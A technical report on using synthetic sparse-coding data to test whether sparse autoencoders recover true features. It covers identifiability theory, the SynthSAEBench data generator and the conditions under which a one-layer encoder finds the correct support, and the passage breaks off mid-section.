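# Sparse coding as a synthetic test of representation learning, and when a one-layer encoder recovers the true support

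## The sparse coding model and what it means to recover it

Sparse coding describes each data point as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. A photograph, for instance, might contain a few dozen edges out of many thousands of possible ones. Researchers usually have only the sums and want to find the directions. If they generate the data themselves, they know which directions went into each sum and can check whether a learning method has found them. They run this check on sparse autoencoders, which are small neural networks trained to find meaningful directions inside larger ones, and on other methods of representation learning, which learn descriptions of data instead of taking them from a human designer.

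The model fits on one line:

x = Az + e

Here x is a data point with d entries. The matrix A is the dictionary, and each of its m unit-length columns is an atom, also known as a ground-truth feature. The sparse code z has m coefficients, only k of them nonzero, and the positions of those k coefficients are the support. The term e is noise. Some versions add a constant offset to every data point, but the equation can omit it because an encoder can cancel it with its bias.

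### Three atoms in a plane

Take two dimensions and three atoms at 120 degrees to one another, an arrangement that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also work through:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Let the coefficients be zero or positive, with at most two of them active. Without noise, the code z = (3, 2, 0) gives

x = 3a₁ + 2a₂ = (3 − 1, 2 × 0.866) = (2, 1.732).

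Recovering z from x is harder, because x gives only two equations for the three unknowns in z. The three atoms sum to zero, so adding the same number to every coefficient doesn't change x. The codes (4, 3, 1), (5, 4, 2) and (103, 102, 100) all produce (2, 1.732), and without a limit on the number of active atoms, so do infinitely many others. The code (1, 1, 1) and the empty code both produce the origin, so no decoder can tell them apart.

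With at most two active atoms, (3, 2, 0) is the only code left. The atoms divide the plane into three sectors, x lies in one of them, and the active atoms are the two along its edges. This uniqueness depends on the ban on negative coefficients as much as on sparsity. If negative values were allowed, (1, 0, −2) and (0, −1, −3) would produce the same x with two active atoms each, and codes would be unique only if the limit dropped to one active atom. Compressed sensing, the theory of when a sparse vector can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries, provides general conditions of this kind.

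Noise causes a different problem. If the true code is (3, 0, 0) and noise moves the data point up by 0.087, the code that fits exactly becomes (3.05, 0.1, 0), which includes an atom that was never active. So an exact fit is the wrong goal for noisy data, and any claim of recovery needs a tolerance.

### From photographs to neural activations

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field modelled a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are the atoms and need not be orthogonal. They minimised a loss with two terms: the squared error of the reconstructed image, and a penalty that grows as activity spreads across more weights. They first fitted the weights to each image, then adjusted the basis functions slightly to reduce the average loss. After training on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural scenes,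 most of the 192 basis functions had become localised, oriented patterns much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex.

When Olshausen and Field introduced the model, they also tested their algorithm on artificial images whose sparse parts they had chosen: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping wave patches known as Gabor functions. The learned functions matched the true parts in all three cases.

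The model became prominent again through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described a layer's activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature, which is Az in different notation. They hypothesised that networks use superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have dimensions (m greater than d) by letting the directions overlap. In one experiment they trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, with their directions in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

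Shi and colleagues work through a simple case by hand that shows why sparsity helps. Two features share a single dimension, x = z₁ − z₂, and each is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A non-linear readout estimates z₁ as the positive part of x and z₂ as the positive part of −x. It fails only when both features are on, which happens with probability p², and it recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. At p = 0.05 that is about 95 per cent. The best linear readout recovers only 50 per cent however rare the features are, so doing better requires a non-linearity.

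People disagree about how well the hypothesis describes real networks, but it suggested an obvious experiment. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, built toy activations from known features and trained a single-layer autoencoder on them. Contrary to some initial expectations, this simple method recovered the features that had generated the data.

### The one-layer encoder and the sparse autoencoder

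A one-layer encoder estimates the code with one matrix multiplication, a bias and a simple non-linearity σ. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds a linear decoder that rebuilds the input from the estimate:

ẑ = σ(Wx + b)
x̂ = Dẑ + c

Each hidden unit is a latent. It owns one row of W, which determines when it fires, and one column of D, which is its learned version of an atom. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the general training loss in the form

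L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(ẑ) + αL_aux.

The first term is the reconstruction error. S penalises codes that are not sparse, and in the standard version it is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The optional last term discourages latents from becoming permanently inactive. The loss does not include A or the true z, so any recovery of the true atoms is a by-product of training for accurate reconstruction with sparse codes.

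Four choices of σ are common. The examples apply them to the pre-activations Wx + b = (2, 0.5, −2.5).

- ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, giving (2, 0.5, 0).
- JumpReLU also zeroes positive values that fall below a threshold; with a threshold of 1 it gives (2, 0, 0).
- TopK keeps the k largest values of each input and zeroes the rest; with k = 1 it also gives (2, 0, 0).
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so that k latents fire on average and the number can vary from one input to the next.

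TopK and BatchTopK impose sparsity directly and need no penalty S.

An SAE differs from Olshausen and Field's method mainly in how it computes the coefficients. Their method searched for the best coefficients separately for each image, which is called per-sample inference. An SAE applies the same fixed map to every input, which takes far less computation but loses some accuracy. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) studies this loss.

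### Dictionary, support and values

An autoencoder encodes an input x as ẑ and decodes ẑ into x̂, and people usually judge it by whether x̂ matches x. In *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) started from the code z that generated the data and asked whether ẑ matches z. "Matches" can mean that a learner recovers the dictionary (the atoms themselves), the support (which atoms are active in a given data point) or the coefficient values (how strongly each is active). The three atoms in the plane are enough to show how these differ.

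| Learner | True code | Code returned | Dictionary | Support | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True atoms, no sparsity limit | (3, 2, 0) | (4, 3, 1) | right | wrong | wrong |
| True atoms, encoder ReLU(Aᵀx) | (3, 2, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0) | right | right | wrong |
| True atoms, encoder ReLU(Aᵀx) | (3, 1, 0) | (2.5, 0, 0) | right | wrong | wrong |
| First two atoms tilted by 10° | (3, 2, 0) | (2.51, 1.38, 0) | wrong | right | wrong |
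| True atoms, exact fit to noisy x | (3, 0, 0) | (3.05, 0.1, 0) | right | wrong | nearly right |

The encoder ReLU(Aᵀx) measures how far x points along each atom. With a single active atom it is exact, because the other two latents receive negative input, which ReLU sets to zero. With the code (3, 2, 0), the second latent receives 2 from its own atom and −1.5 from the first. That −1.5 is interference, the part of a latent's input that comes from active atoms other than its own. The total is still positive, so the latent fires, but it outputs 0.5 instead of 2. If the second coefficient were 1, the total would be −0.5 and the latent would output 0 even though its atom is active.

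A better encoder would get both of those codes right. The tilted atoms are harder to detect because the reconstruction does not reveal them. Suppose the first two atoms only ever appear together, each with a coefficient between 1 and 3, and the third only ever appears alone. Combinations of the first two then fill only the middle of the sector between them. Two directions 10 degrees inside the sector's edges reconstruct every one of these points exactly, with the right two latents active each time, even though the directions are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

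Even a correct dictionary may not determine the support. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that for some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs. Similarly, if three atoms sum to zero, the signed codes (3, 2, 0) and (1, 0, −2) give the same reconstruction with different supports.

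The noisy case in the last row has a practical counterpart. When O'Neill and colleagues ran an iterative sparse coding method on activations of the language model GPT-2, none of the coefficients came out exactly zero. The codes had a usable support, of about 19 active entries per input, only after they discarded values below 0.00001. The number of "active" atoms can therefore depend on a cut-off that the experimenter picks.

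Exact coefficient values are the hardest target to recover. They contain the support, and given enough varied codes they also determine the dictionary, since x = Az with z known is an ordinary linear regression. But an encoder can learn the values without learning a dictionary. In one experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders directly on the true codes, without a decoder.

### What no learner can recover

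Some differences between the learned and the true answer carry no information and should not count as errors. Let P be a matrix that reorders entries and S a diagonal matrix that rescales them. Then

Az = (APS)(S⁻¹Pᵀz),

and the right-hand side is another dictionary with another code, equally sparse, that produces the same data.

The order of the atoms is always arbitrary. Listing them as a₂, a₁, a₃ with the code (2, 3, 0) leaves x unchanged. Scale is also arbitrary, since an atom twice as long with half the coefficient makes the same contribution, but fixing every atom at length one removes this ambiguity. Training with an L1 penalty makes this constraint necessary, because otherwise growing the decoder's columns and shrinking the coefficients could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

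The sign of a dictionary direction can't be determined when coefficients can be negative, because −a₁ with coefficient −3 contributes the same vector as a₁ with coefficient 3. Non-negative codes remove this ambiguity, but if the data contain both positive and negative multiples of a direction, a ReLU or TopK autoencoder needs two latents to represent it. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that found such pairs of nearly opposite directions in trained dictionaries.

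A learner may also have more latents than there are atoms. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still counts recovery as full if the extra latents stay at zero. Any fair comparison must therefore pair learned atoms with true ones before measuring how close they are.

### Why a known answer helps

For the activations of a real language model, the true A and z are unknown. Researchers can still measure how well an SAE reconstructs its input, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that it has recovered the atoms. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with 3,200 known atoms in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Three widely used kinds of SAE explained between 67 and 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the atoms. On real activations, researchers could not have detected this failure from the reconstruction scores.

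Researchers can also check whether training runs agree without knowing the truth. Nelson and colleagues base their definition of identifiability on this agreement, requiring that two SAEs trained independently on the same distribution learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. They treat this as a prerequisite for recovering the true atoms. If two runs disagree, at least one has failed to find them, though runs that agree may share a mistake.

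Synthetic data allows a direct comparison with the ground truth, which can distinguish a bad dictionary from a bad encoder. It can also be used to test evaluation metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes training SAEs on synthetic data to see whether the scores used on language models track true quality.

Such data can be large-scale. The standard SynthSAEBench model has 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard success on it as a minimum requirement, because an SAE design that fails on data constructed as sparse sums is unlikely to work on a language model. Inferring success on a real network from success on synthetic data requires assuming that real activations are also sparse sums.

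## Building the synthetic data and checking that it can be decoded

To generate sparse coding data, researchers draw a dictionary once. For each data point, they pick a support, give each active atom a coefficient, add up the scaled atoms and sometimes add noise. These choices affect how hard the atoms are to find. Some combinations produce data that no practical method can decode, even when given the true dictionary, so researchers should rule those out before training.

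### The dictionary

Most generators draw each atom from a normal distribution and scale it to unit length, which gives a random direction. Two random atoms in d dimensions have an inner product of typical size 1/√d, or 0.036 when d is 768. In a dictionary of thousands, though, each atom has a much larger inner product with a few of the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore find each atom's largest absolute inner product with any other atom and average these values over the dictionary. For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the average is about 0.15.

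This overlap depends much more on the dimension d than on the number of atoms m. It shrinks as 1/√d but grows only as √(log m). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion random atoms in 6,000 dimensions would have an average largest overlap below 0.1.

Some generators also orthogonalise the atoms, using gradient descent to reduce the sum of their squared inner products. This reduces overlap substantially only when the number of atoms, m, is not much larger than the dimension, d. Random atoms have an average squared inner product of 1/d, and no arrangement of m > d unit vectors can bring it below (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). Orthogonalising can therefore remove at most a share (d − 1)/(m − 1) of the squared overlap. This limit is under 5 per cent for 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, but about 77 per cent for the 1,000 atoms in 768 dimensions that Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) built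 by gradient descent in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

With no more atoms than dimensions, the overlap can disappear. Decode Research's *Synthetic Data*, a guide to the SAELens software library, has an example with 16 orthogonal atoms in 32 dimensions. With orthogonal atoms and no noise, Aᵀx equals z exactly. This is a good first test of a training script because a learner that fails it probably has a bug, but it doesn't test how the learner handles superposition.

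*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) normalises the rows of A instead of its columns. In its 47-dimensional setting, this makes the atoms vary in length by about 10 per cent, and the longer ones are slightly easier to detect.

### The support

The simplest generators activate exactly k atoms per data point, chosen uniformly at random. O'Neill and colleagues do this with 3 of 16 atoms and, in a larger version, 20 of 1,000. A constant k suits TopK encoders, which always return the same number of active latents.

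In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each of the 3,200 atoms is active independently with probability 0.00625. The mean number of active atoms is 20, but the standard deviation is about 4.5, and only about 9 per cent of points have exactly 20. On the other points, a TopK encoder with k = 20 returns the wrong number of latents.

Real data has a long tail of rare concepts, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests log-uniform firing frequencies as well as equal ones. The log-uniform frequencies range from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 316,000. In 200 million data points, an atom with the lowest frequency would appear only about 630 times, and ignoring it would add almost nothing to the average reconstruction error. Zipf distributions are also common. In these, the i-th most frequent atom fires with probability proportional to i^(−α). The Zipf version by O'Neill and colleagues also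 gives frequent atoms larger coefficients, which makes rare atoms even harder to learn.

Atoms can also depend on one another. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correlate their firing with a Gaussian copula. The generator draws one standard normal variable per atom, with chosen correlations between the variables. Atom i fires when its variable exceeds a threshold, which is set so that this happens with probability pᵢ. The correlations therefore change how often atoms fire together, but not how often each one fires. For example, if two atoms each fire on 5 per cent of points, both thresholds are 1.645. The atoms fire together on 0.25 per cent of points if their variables are independent, and on about 1.2 per cent if the variables have a correlation of 0.5.

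A full correlation matrix for 16,384 atoms would have 268 million entries. The generator instead builds the correlations from a small number of random factors that all atoms share. With the benchmark's standard settings, the correlation between two atoms' variables is weak, typically about 0.05 in magnitude. If correlations were stronger, an SAE would gain more by merging two atoms into one latent.

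A hierarchy creates much stronger dependence. For example, a "golden retriever" atom can fire only when its parent "dog" fires. The generator first samples every atom independently of the hierarchy, then sets a child's coefficient to zero wherever its parent is inactive. If siblings are mutually exclusive, it also keeps one of the remaining active siblings at random and sets the others to zero.

Both steps make the children rarer than intended, so the generator raises their sampling probabilities in advance. Suppose a parent fires on 10 per cent of points and each of its four children should fire on 2 per cent:

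- Dividing by the parent's rate gives each child a sampling probability of 0.02/0.10 = 0.2.
- Each child then has on average 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 competing siblings when the parent is active, so the generator multiplies its probability by 1.6, which gives 0.32.
- After the random choice of winners, each child fires on about 1.97 per cent of points. Without the factor of 1.6 it would fire on 1.48 per cent.

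The correction can't always work, because mutually exclusive children cannot together fire more often than their parent, however high their sampling probabilities. Correlations between atoms also make the correction less accurate. Measuring the frequencies on sampled data is therefore safer than taking them from the configuration.

Mutual exclusion makes decoding a little easier, since siblings never interfere with each other. Parent-child pairs make learning harder, because the child's direction never appears in the data without the parent's. SynthSAEBench also multiplies the child's coefficient by the parent's relative strength, so the coefficients of "dog" and "golden retriever" rise and fall together. A single latent pointing in the combined direction can then reconstruct both quite well.

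### Coefficients and noise

The sign of the coefficients matters for a ReLU encoder because its latents can't output negative values. O'Neill and colleagues draw their coefficients from a standard normal distribution, so half are negative. With 3 of 16 atoms active, even a latent that reproduced every positive coefficient of its atom exactly and output zero otherwise would have a correlation of only 0.73 with the true coefficient. Part of any low score on such data therefore comes from the signs, a problem that non-negative coefficients avoid.

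The smallest coefficients are the hardest to detect because interference or noise can easily hide them. About 8 per cent of standard normal coefficients lie within 0.1 of zero. Barin-Pacela and colleagues draw coefficients uniformly between 0 and 1, so 10 per cent fall below 0.1. The log-normal coefficients in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* have a median of 1 and almost never fall below 0.1. With the normal and uniform distributions, even a good encoder will miss some active atoms, and support scores should allow for this.

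When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of the coefficients, SAEs learned the directions of the atoms better but became worse at detecting when the atoms fired. A larger standard deviation also produces more zeros, because the generator draws each active coefficient from a normal distribution and clips negative values to zero. In the most extreme version, with means between 4 and 5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the draws are negative, so those atoms contribute nothing to the data point even though they were supposed to fire. To avoid counting them as active, researchers should take the true support from the final coefficients, after the generator has applied the clipping and the hierarchy.

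None of these generators adds noise, so a learner with the right codes and dictionary can reconstruct the data perfectly, which makes results easier to interpret. Real activations probably contain something that no sparse code explains, so a noisy version is a useful second test.

Noise affects reconstruction much more than detection. If it has standard deviation s in every coordinate, its total length is about s√d, but it shifts the inner product with any single atom by only about s. Adding noise with s = 0.5 to SynthSAEBench would make about a fifth of the total variance impossible to explain with the true atoms, but it would shift the inner product with any single atom by only about 0.5, compared with typical coefficients of 4 to 5.

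### The SynthSAEBench-16k configuration

The standard version of SynthSAEBench combines most of these options. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish the model and the code that builds it, so others can reproduce it or change one setting at a time.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Atoms (m) | 16,384 |
| Dimensions (d) | 768 |
| Dictionary | random unit vectors, orthogonalised for 100 steps |
| Constant offset | random direction, length 0.5 |
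| Base firing probabilities | Zipf with exponent 0.5, between 0.4 and 0.0005 |
| Mean number of active atoms (L0) | about 34 |
| Correlations | 25 shared factors, scale 0.1 |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, four children per parent, three levels below the root |
| Mutual exclusion | at most one active child per parent |
| Mean coefficient | from 5.0 for the most frequent atom to 4.0 for the rarest |
| Standard deviation of coefficients | differs by atom: absolute value of a normal draw with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 |
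| Child coefficients | scaled by the parent's strength |
| Noise | none |

The trees contain 10,880 atoms, and the other 5,504 have neither parents nor children. Because siblings exclude each other, each tree contributes at most one chain of four active atoms to a data point.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the data points an average length of 28, with a standard deviation of 5, to match activations in the small language model Pythia-160m. They estimate that the overlap between atoms is similar to what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2,000 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features such a model has, so this is a guess at a realistic level of difficulty. They also say they don't know the right settings for correlation or hierarchy.

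One H100 graphics processor generates about 300,000 points per second, so the recommended 200 million take about 11 minutes. Even an atom that fires at the lowest base rate, 0.0005, would appear in about 100,000 of those points.

The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of atoms, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs trained on language models to also have too few latents for all the features. Of the 34 atoms active on an average point, about 25 are among the 4,096 most frequent. An SAE that represented those 4,096 perfectly and ignored the rest would miss the other nine and, given the sizes of the coefficients, explain only about three-quarters of the variance. If an SAE explains more than that, its latents might simply have mixed in parts of other atoms.

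### When a data point determines its code

The first check is whether someone who knew the true dictionary could work out the code of a single data point. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call this property code-level identifiability.

If two different codes z and z′, each with at most k active atoms, give the same noiseless point, then A(z − z′) = 0. Their supports may be disjoint, so z − z′ can have up to 2k non-zero entries. Two different codes can therefore give the same point only if some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. This is why conditions for recovering k active atoms involve sets of 2k atoms.

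The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. If spark(A) > 2k, every code with at most k active atoms is unique. The three atoms at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. This is the same limit found earlier for codes that may contain negative coefficients.

Random atoms in d dimensions have a spark of d + 1 with probability one, so k-sparse codes are unique for any k up to d/2. Even then, two very different codes may produce points so close together that a little noise makes them indistinguishable, and finding the right code may require trying every possible support.

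The restricted isometry property addresses the problem of noise. A dictionary has this property at order s, with constant δ < 1, if

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Ah‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every vector h with at most s non-zero entries. At order 2k, h can be the difference between any two codes with k active atoms. Their data points are then at least √(1 − δ)‖h‖ apart, so codes that differ a lot also produce data that differ a lot. For the three atoms in the plane, δ is 0.5 at order 2. At order 3 the smallest possible δ is 1, because the code (1, 1, 1) produces the origin, and the guarantee disappears.

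Checking these conditions directly is infeasible for a large dictionary. With k = 34, it would mean checking every set of 68 atoms, and SynthSAEBench has about 10¹⁹⁰ of them. A simpler test uses the coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two atoms. The codes are unique whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1. But μ is at least 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, so this test guarantees uniqueness for at most three active atoms. The condition is so strict because it allows for the worst case, where every overlap is as large as μ and they all add up. Random overlaps are mostly smaller and partly cancel.

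Compressed sensing gives a much better result for random dictionaries. With high probability they satisfy the restricted isometry property once

d ≥ C k ln(m/k)

for some constant C. The expression k ln(m/k) is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible supports, so the required dimension grows with the amount of information it takes to specify which atoms are active. Doubling m adds only about 0.7Ck dimensions, while doubling k nearly doubles the requirement when k is a small fraction of m.

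### When the data determine the dictionary

An SAE has to find the dictionary as well as the codes. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that noiseless data can determine both. They assumed that the dictionary satisfies the spark condition and that the data include k + 1 random codes from each possible support of size k. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of m atoms that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active atoms per point, matches the true dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms. The codes match in the same way.

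The case k = 2 shows why the variety of supports matters. Points that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and points that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. In three or more dimensions, the two planes meet in a line along the direction of atom 1. If atoms 1 and 2 always appear together, there is no second plane with which to distinguish their directions. The earlier example with the tilted atoms failed for this reason.

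Hillar and Sommer describe an earlier experiment consistent with the theorem. Researchers used a random matrix to compress 16-by-16-pixel image patches to half their dimension, then ran sparse coding on the result. The learned dictionary looked like noise, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches recovered the familiar edge-like patterns, so the codes could still be recovered after compression.

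The number of samples used in the theorem grows quickly with the size of the problem. With 3 of 16 atoms active there are 560 supports, and four codes from each make 2,240, more than twice the 1,024 training points that O'Neill and colleagues use when both the codes and the dictionary are unknown. With 10 of 100 atoms active, the theorem uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ codes, and for SynthSAEBench the number exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. These numbers are sufficient but far larger than necessary. In the setting with 100 atoms, Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned a dictionary from about 1,000 points and used it to recover the codes almost perfectly.

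The theorem also doesn't cover SynthSAEBench, where many supports never occur because siblings never fire together and children never fire without their parents. It therefore doesn't rule out a second dictionary that fits the data equally well, though one may not exist. The theorem assumes exact reconstruction, so it doesn't apply to an SAE that explains 70 per cent of the variance either.

Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, allowed for noise and for outliers, which are data points that don't follow the model at all. They studied the usual sparse coding loss with an L1 penalty and proved that with high probability it has a local minimum near the true dictionary. As the noise and the penalty shrink, that minimum can lie closer and closer to the truth. The proof requires several things of the data:

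- For any atom, the absolute overlaps with any k others must sum to at most 1/4.
- Active coefficients must stay above some minimum size, and the code as a whole must not be too large.
- Without noise, the number of samples must be of order d × m³. With noise, it also grows as the required accuracy becomes finer.

The active coefficients only need to be loosely uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than the independence most earlier proofs assumed. But the condition on overlaps is strict. In SynthSAEBench, an atom's largest overlap is typically 0.15, and two overlaps of about that size add up to more than 1/4, so the guarantee covers at most one active atom. Ignoring constants, it would also require about 3 × 10¹⁵ samples for that benchmark.

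The result also shows only that a good minimum exists, and training may still end up in a different one. Gribonval and colleagues list other analyses that provide efficient algorithms and need far fewer samples, in one case on the order of m log(dm). That case assumes noiseless data and coefficients of plus or minus one, but another of the algorithms tolerates noise.

The theorems show which properties of a realistic synthetic data set help, the most important being varied supports, small overlaps and coefficients well away from zero. But they rarely guarantee that a particular data set is good enough.

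### A rule of thumb for decoding

For the codes, experiments provide a more practical test. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the true dictionary to FISTA, a per-sample inference algorithm that repeatedly reduces the reconstruction error and shrinks the coefficients towards zero. They varied the number of dimensions for dictionaries of 50, 100 and 200 atoms, with 3, 5 or 10 active. As the dimension increased, recovery switched sharply from poor to nearly perfect, at a point consistent with C = 2. This suggests a rule of thumb:

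d ≥ 2k ln(m/k)

The table below applies the rule to six published settings. The required dimensions and verdicts were calculated for this report and do not come from the papers. The calculation is approximate, so a near miss or a narrow pass means little.

| Setting | m | d | k | Dimensions required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, small | 16 | 8 | 3 | 10 | fails |
| O'Neill and colleagues, large | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 156 | passes |
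| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 100 | 47 | 10 | 46 | just passes |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 on average | 203 | fails |
| SynthSAEBench-16k | 16,384 | 768 | 34 on average | 420 | passes |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | about 10 | 92 | passes |

The small setting with 16 atoms is a borderline case. O'Neill and colleagues use C = 1 in their own criterion, which requires only 5 dimensions, so they count the setting as solvable. They are right in the sense that random atoms give unique codes, which a computer could find by trying all 560 supports. The rule predicts only that a standard L1 method such as FISTA will often fail.

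The setting from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fails more clearly. It has half the required dimensions, and it narrowly fails even with C = 1. Its codes are also unique in principle, but an exhaustive search would have to check about 5 × 10⁵¹ supports. The number of active atoms varies between points, but only those with eight or fewer would pass, which is about 1 point in 500.

SynthSAEBench satisfies the rule by a wider margin. A data point would need about 70 active atoms, twice the average, before the rule required more than the benchmark's 768 dimensions. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also test versions with between 256 and 1,536 dimensions, and the smallest has far fewer than the 420 that the rule requires for an average data point. Poor codes in that version may be due to the data.

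The rule is only a rough guide. It is based on experiments with at most 200 atoms, so applying it to 16,384 is a big extrapolation. It also ignores correlation and hierarchy. Finally, it comes from a decoder that allows negative coefficients, which makes recovery harder when the true ones are all positive. For the three atoms in the plane, such a decoder would replace the true code (3, 2, 0) with (1, 0, −2), because the absolute values sum to 3 instead of 5. A decoder restricted to nonnegative coefficients would recover the true code.

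It is therefore best to use the rule to choose a setting and then test the data directly. Researchers can run FISTA with the true dictionary on a few thousand points and compare its codes with the true codes. They need to tune the L1 penalty, since a bad choice can make decodable data seem impossible to decode. Barin-Pacela and colleagues got the best results with penalties between about 0.1 and 0.5 for coefficients between 0 and 1, and larger coefficients would need a larger penalty.

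Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a simple classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent atoms in SynthSAEBench, using the true firings as labels. The classifiers were right about 98 per cent of the time when they reported an atom as active, and they found about 97 per cent of the firings. A linear readout with a threshold can therefore extract most of the information about these atoms from the data.

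If a well-tuned decoder can't recover the codes even with the true dictionary, an SAE's failure to recover them is not evidence against its encoder. The dictionary may still be learnable. Each code has to be inferred from a single data point, but a learner can estimate an atom's direction from all the points where the atom is active, which averages out much of the interference from other atoms.

In the setting with 3,200 atoms, for example, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the atoms when all were equally frequent, even though their codes can't be recovered under the rule. Having too few dimensions might explain why the three other SAE designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* produced poor codes, but it can't explain why they missed nearly all the atoms.

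## When a one-layer encoder finds the right support

A one-layer encoder makes only one pass over each data point, so it may fail on data that FISTA can decode. To see where it fails, suppose it already has the true dictionary, with W = Aᵀ. Training then plays no part, and the only question is whether the latents that fire are the ones whose atoms are active.

### Signal, interference and noise

With W = Aᵀ, latent i computes the inner product of its atom with the data point. Substituting x = Az + e splits this number into three parts:

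aᵢᵀx = zᵢ + Σ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩zⱼ + ⟨aᵢ, e⟩, where the sum runs over the other active atoms j.

The first part is the signal, which equals the true coefficient because atoms have unit length. The sum is the interference, and the last part is the noise along the atom. An inactive latent has no signal, so everything it receives is error.

The encoder finds the support by comparing these numbers with a threshold τ. It succeeds if every active latent lands above τ and every inactive one below. Such a threshold exists whenever the weakest active latent receives more than the strongest inactive one. (The coefficients here are positive. For signed coefficients, the same argument applies to absolute values.)

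A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder uses the same threshold for every input, so that threshold must separate active from inactive latents across the whole data set. TopK only needs each input's active latents to have larger pre-activations than its inactive ones, but it must be given the number of active atoms.

### The worst case

Suppose that there is no noise and that all active coefficients lie between z_min and z_max. No overlap between two atoms is larger than the coherence μ. An active latent suffers interference from k − 1 other atoms, so it receives at least z_min − (k − 1)μz_max. An inactive latent suffers interference from all k and receives at most kμz_max. A threshold fits between them if

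z_min − (k − 1)μz_max > kμz_max,

which rearranges to

k < ½(1 + z_min/(μz_max)).

Noise makes the gap smaller. In the worst case it points along an atom, so noise of length ε can lower the weakest active latent by ε and raise the strongest inactive one by ε. This lowers the limit on k by ε/(μz_max). Papyan, Romano and Elad proved this condition in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) for networks whose latents each see only a patch of the input, and noted that it also holds for ordinary fully connected layers.

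The ratio z_min/z_max appears because interference from a strong atom can mask a weak one. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) analyses two slower methods that avoid this problem. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks one atom at a time and removes the contribution of those it has already picked. Basis pursuit looks for the code with the smallest L1 norm that reproduces the input exactly. Both succeed if k < ½(1 + 1/μ), whatever the sizes of the coefficients. If μ is 0.1 and the largest coefficient is ten times the smallest, this condition allows up to five active atoms, while the condition for thresholding doesn't allow even one.

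The thresholding condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the three atoms in the plane, μ is 0.5, so the condition guarantees recovery only when one atom is active. Yet the encoder ReLU(Aᵀx) recovered the support of (3, 2, 0), which has two active atoms. All the overlaps in that dictionary are negative, so when the coefficients are positive, interference pushes inactive latents below zero and they don't fire.

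In a large dictionary the condition is very restrictive, however well the atoms are arranged. When m is much larger than d, the same limit that restricts orthogonalising keeps μ at about 1/√d or more. The condition can therefore hold for at most about √d/2 active atoms, so the number of dimensions has to grow with the square of k. With 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035, and the condition guarantees the right support for no more than 14 active atoms.

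### The typical case

The overlaps of random atoms average zero and partly cancel, so interference is usually far below the worst case. Each overlap has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so if k atoms are active with coefficients of 1, the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d).

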